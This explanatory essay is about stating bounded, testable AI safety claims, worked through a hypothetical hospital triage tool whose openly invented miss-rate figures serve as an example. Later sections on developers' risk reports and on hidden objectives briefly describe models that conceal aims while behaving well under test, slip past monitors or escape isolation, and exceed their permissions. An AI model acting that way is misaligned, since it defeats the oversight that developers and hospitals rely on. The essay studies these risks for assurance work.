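Suppose a company sells a triage tool to hospital emergency departments. When a patient arrives, a nurse types in the symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. The tool, which uses another company's language model, then marks the patient "urgent" or "can wait". The seller advertises the tool as "safe and unbiased".

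The most serious harm is a miss, where the tool marks an urgent patient "can wait". The next table lists invented but plausible evidence for each way a miss could happen.

| What goes wrong | Evidence | Share of urgent patients |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses someone under tested conditions | 4 misses among 6,000 urgent patients | 0.17% |
| The test data wrongly record an urgent patient as able to wait | 10 such errors in 2,000 urgent patients' files | 0.92% |
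| The patient is outside the operating conditions | Arrival records and judgement | 0.20% |
| The tool runs in an untested configuration | The provider's logs and judgement | 0.10% |
| A chip calculates wrongly | Meta's fault rate for eight cards, if each fault spoils a day's answers | 0.01% |
| **Total** | | **1.40%** |

The first two figures are upper bounds at 97.5% confidence, so the total is an upper bound with at least 95% confidence if the other three figures are not underestimates. Adding the figures is safe even if the problems are related, because a patient affected by two of them is counted twice, which can only raise the total. The total also counts every problem in the last four rows as a miss. Kläs and colleagues similarly count every input outside the operating conditions as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything a developer left out.

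The total depends mostly on the largest figure. If the company tested ten times as many patients and found misses at the same rate, the first figure would fall to 0.09% and the total to 1.32%. Halving the bound on label errors would lower the total to 0.94%. The company should therefore pay doctors to correct labels before it pays for more tests.

A developer can also set the overall failure limit first and then work out what failure rate to accept in testing. In Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example, the car's network may miss at most 0.2% of signs. They allow 0.05% for signs outside the operating conditions, perhaps because the car has crossed from Germany into France or because Germany has redesigned the sign, and another 0.1% for wrong labels. That leaves 0.05% for misses in the test.

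### When safeguards multiply

A second safeguard can bring the risk down much faster than better labels can. Suppose a nurse looks again at every patient the tool marks "can wait", and normally overlooks one urgent patient in ten. If the nurse's mistakes are independent of the tool's, both miss at most 0.14% of urgent patients. But a patient with mild symptoms may fool both. The correct calculation is

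P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(nurse misses, given that the tool has missed)

The result is 0.7% if the nurse overlooks half of the patients the tool misses, and still 1.4% if the nurse always trusts the tool. The same problem arises if the hospital replaces the nurse with a second AI tool built on the same upstream model.

The company can measure this conditional probability by giving nurses the files of patients the tool missed, mixed in with other patients' files. However, it knows of only four missed patients, and a safer tool would leave it even fewer cases for testing its safeguards. Even if the nurses caught all four, the company could say with 95% confidence only that they catch at least 47% of the patients the tool misses.

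Kläs and colleagues had more failures to work with. In their example, a monitor that flags doubtful answers catches 85 of about 200 missed stop signs. They assume a cautious catch rate of 30%, which raises the permitted rate of test misses from 0.05% to 0.11%. The higher limit is a little generous, because they measured the monitor on misses the test recorded but also apply the 30% to misses hidden by wrong labels. The monitor may also fail to flag signs that both the annotators and the network got wrong. If it catches none of the hidden misses, the permitted rate is only about 0.07%.

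They also discuss detectors that warn when a system is outside its operating conditions. Satellite positioning reliably shows whether the car has left Germany, so they include that check in the calculation. They recommend more general detectors as a last line of defence but leave them out of the calculation, because nobody has a representative collection of unfamiliar inputs to test them on.

### Rewriting "safe and unbiased"

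The 1.4% total is only part of a safety claim, because a hospital also needs to know when the figure applies and when to stop relying on it. The company could replace its slogan with the following:

| Part of the claim | The triage tool |
|---|---|
| Harm | The tool marks a patient "can wait" who needs a doctor within 15 minutes |
| Rate and confidence | At most 1.4% of such patients, at 95% confidence if the assumptions hold |
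| Operating conditions | Adults in the emergency departments of three named hospitals, with complete notes in English |
| Configuration | Version 3.2 of the tool, with the listed model version, server software, hardware and settings |
| Assumptions | Future patients resemble those in the test, reviewers found the label errors, and the three judged figures are high enough |
| Evidence for each assumption | A comparison with last year's arrivals, a second review of 200 files, arrival records, the provider's logs and published chip fault rates |
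| Not tested | Children, deliberate attacks, and whether nurses become less careful when they use the tool |
| Monitoring | Doctors review everyone who gets worse while waiting, and 200 random files a month |
| Withdrawal | The company withdraws the claim if the configuration changes without new tests, or if a hospital finds three misses in a month |

The limit of three misses a month is stricter than the claim's bound of 1.4%, which would allow seven misses at a hospital with 500 urgent patients a month. At the rate in the test, 4 in 6,000, that hospital would have three or more misses in only about one month in 200. Three misses in a month would therefore suggest that an assumption had failed, even if the rate was still below 1.4%.

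"Unbiased" also needs a definition that a test can check. The company could compare the tool's miss rates for different groups.

| Group | Misses in the test | Upper bound at 95% confidence, if the labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3 of 3,000 | 0.26% |
| Men | 1 of 3,000 | 0.16% |
| Patients who needed an interpreter | 0 of 150 | 2% |

The tool missed three women and one man. With so few misses, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so the test can't establish whether the tool is biased against women. Patients who needed an interpreter had the lowest observed miss rate but the highest upper bound, because there were so few of them.

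The labels could also hide a bias. If the doctors whose decisions became the labels tended to underestimate women's pain, a tool that made the same mistake would score well. The company should therefore also check the labels for errors in each group. It could then publish this table instead of the word "unbiased".

### Describing the operating conditions

"Adults in three hospitals" is a short description of the operating conditions, and the company may have left some out. Khlaaf proposes listing the conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and language, and assets such as data. Assessors then go through combinations of entries and ask what could go wrong in each. They record how likely and how severe each hazard is, and repeat the assessment after every attempt to reduce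 a hazard.

Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups. Combining "training data" with "race" leads the assessor to consider that the classifier could miss cancer on darker skin. For the triage tool, combining "input data" with "pregnancy" might reveal that the form has no field for pregnancy, although the same symptoms can be more urgent in a pregnant patient.

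Khlaaf lists roles that a person supervising an AI system might have. One is to correct the system's mistakes. Another, "warm body", suggests someone who is there mainly so that a human is present. A safety claim that relies on the nurse should specify which role the nurse has and whether the hospital allows enough time for it.

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. A language model's supplier may not know that a hospital uses the model for triage, so the triage company has to make that assessment itself. The method helps assessors find hazards, but Khlaaf leaves estimating their likelihood to other research.

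### What a safety case adds

A complete claim has many parts, and a safety case shows how they fit together. Safety-critical industries have traditionally used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for the most capable AI models as "nascent".

The triage tool's safety case would put the 1.4% claim at the top, followed by the five figures that make up that total. Under each figure, the company would list the evidence and assumptions. A hospital that doubted the 0.10% for untested configurations could then look up the logs behind it and see how the total would change if the figure were wrong.

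The case should also record unresolved doubts. For instance, the doctors who reviewed the labels may tend to miss the same errors as the doctors who created the labels. If the reviewers found only half of the errors, the bound for labels would double to 1.84% and the total would rise to about 2.3%. The company could put this calculation next to the label evidence, name someone to investigate and set a deadline.

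Kläs and colleagues recommend arguing separately that the system meets a numerical limit and that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. If the triage tool met its limit but ignored the patient's temperature, the company would still have to fix it to make the second argument. The second argument isn't enough on its own either, because they report that making data errors negligible would usually cost far more than is reasonable. The developer therefore also has to count the errors that remain.

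Some requirements can't naturally be expressed as a number. For the choice of network design, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring a set number of independent experts to approve the developer's reasons. An auditor can check whether the experts approved them, but the experts may all be wrong. A safety case lets readers see such judgements without ensuring that they are correct, and it is usually written by the company that wants to sell the product.

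### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their claims

Developers of the most capable models give most of their overall risk ratings in words. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It defined sabotage as autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, and excluded cases where intentional harm by people plays a central role. This definition makes the harm and scope fairly clear, but the rating has no number or confidence level.

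Anthropic's system cards from the following months use similar wording:

| Model and date | Rating |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | Catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations" |
| Sonnet 5, June | "Very low alignment risk", though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Opus 5, July | No new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low" |

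Anthropic (2026) makes its safety claim for Opus 4.8 conditional on the company's safeguards, so readers know the claim may not hold without them. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic admits the risk has risen, but readers can't tell by how much, or how far it could rise before "very low" became "low".

The rating for Opus 5 depends on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic says Opus 5 is not more capable overall. Comparing models saves work, but a model that is less capable overall may still be worse in one respect, or more willing to do harm. An error in the assessment of Fable 5 would also affect the rating for Opus 5.

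An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects to a similar comparison. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not exceed the capabilities of the earlier Mythos Preview. The critique argues that the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence" in places, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It also says that Anthropic used very similar AI models as judges. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

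A safety claim also depends on the model's configuration. In September, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A customer reading a claim about "the model" would not know which level of safeguards it applied to.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to training, before a product exists. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As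 Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the proposals would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also stated that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so during training the company relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. This admission is useful because it shows that the company is trying not to assume that alignment alone will prevent harm.

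OpenAI argues that if one layer of protection fails, others can help. As with the nurse and the triage tool, they help less if they tend to fail for the same reasons. A model capable enough to find a gap in its isolation might also be able to avoid detection by the monitor.

OpenAI has also stopped relying on earlier test results when new evidence contradicted them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that its staff were using for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions. If a safety case stated in advance which results would lead the company to pause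 or cancel a model, outsiders could check whether the company did so.

### Hidden objectives

Some safety claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, can't be restated as a failure rate measured in a test. A model with a hidden objective pursues an aim its developer did not intend, and might behave well whenever it detects a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot rule out such an objective. A model that hides its objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

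Passing tests is evidence against a hidden aim only if a model with one would sometimes fail. Suppose a developer initially gives a model a 1% chance of having a hidden aim, and a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden aim also always passes, then by Bayes' rule the probability is still 1% after a million tests. But if it reveals the aim in one test in 1,000, at random, it has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and passing them all would lower the probability of a hidden aim from 1% to about 0.05%. The developer has to assume how often such a model would reveal its aim, because the same tests can't establish that.

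Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to support narrower claims, such as a limit on bias, robustness under specified conditions, or the presence of a capability. The claim about the triage tool's miss rate is one of these narrower claims. A test can also show that a model can write working malware, because a single success proves it. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that it can't.

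They want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method uses a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the model's internal calculations. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers in that study had access to these calculations, which outside verifiers usually don't have.

Seth and Sankarapu admit that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. A probe may give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, so they propose combining it with two other kinds of evidence. Developers would identify which components produce the safe behaviour and show that the behaviour appeared during safety training. Seth and Sankarapu say regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if this combination proves unreliable.

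The paper's logical argument is stronger than its survey of 21 laws and other governance documents, because only four of them were checked against the original text. The paper says its position would change if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

*We need 3rd party training run assessments* suggests that outside assessors could also gather evidence from earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received in training and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model that later learned to hide an aim might have revealed it in an earlier version. This would help only if the assessors could see enough of the training and the model had not already learned to hide the aim.

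Until such methods are reliable, a developer should list hidden objectives under "not tested" or "not established", even if the model has passed every behavioural test. The developer can still make a narrower claim about what its safeguards would prevent if the model did have a harmful aim. That claim depends on the safeguards, which engineers can attack to measure how well they work.

### False precision and public confusion

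Critics can object that bounded claims give false precision. Three of the five figures behind the triage tool's 1.4% are partly or wholly judgements, and writing them as percentages makes them look measured. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for one component's measurements can create false confidence, because their effect on the whole system's safety may be unclear.

The objection is a good reason to round the total up to 2%, mark which figures are judgements, and give no figure for deliberate attacks. It is a weaker reason to go back to words instead of figures. "Very low" conceals the same judgements, and one reader may take it to mean one in 100 and another one in a million. If a hospital finds far more misses than a numerical claim allows, it can show that the claim was wrong, but it would struggle to show that "very low" was wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues also keep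 thresholds, and recommend that experts in safety, AI and the application judge the evidence together and record why it is adequate.

The other objection is that bounded claims confuse the public. A frightened patient won't read a table with nine rows, and might take "at most 1.4%" to mean that the tool will miss 14 urgent patients in every 1,000. The test found fewer than one in 1,000, and most of the bound comes from what the company doesn't know about its labels. The figure could also put people off a tool that is safer than the alternative. If nurses working alone miss 1% of urgent patients on average, comparing that average with the tool's worst case could make the tool look worse than it is. A fair comparison would use the same kind of estimate for both.

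The company can write different versions for different readers, as long as the short ones promise no more than the full claim. Regulators would get the safety case, and hospitals would get the full claim. A notice in the waiting room could read: "A computer helps our nurses decide who needs a doctor first. It can make mistakes, so a nurse also checks every patient. Tell us at once if you feel worse." The hospital can check whether patients understand the notice by asking some to explain it in their own words.
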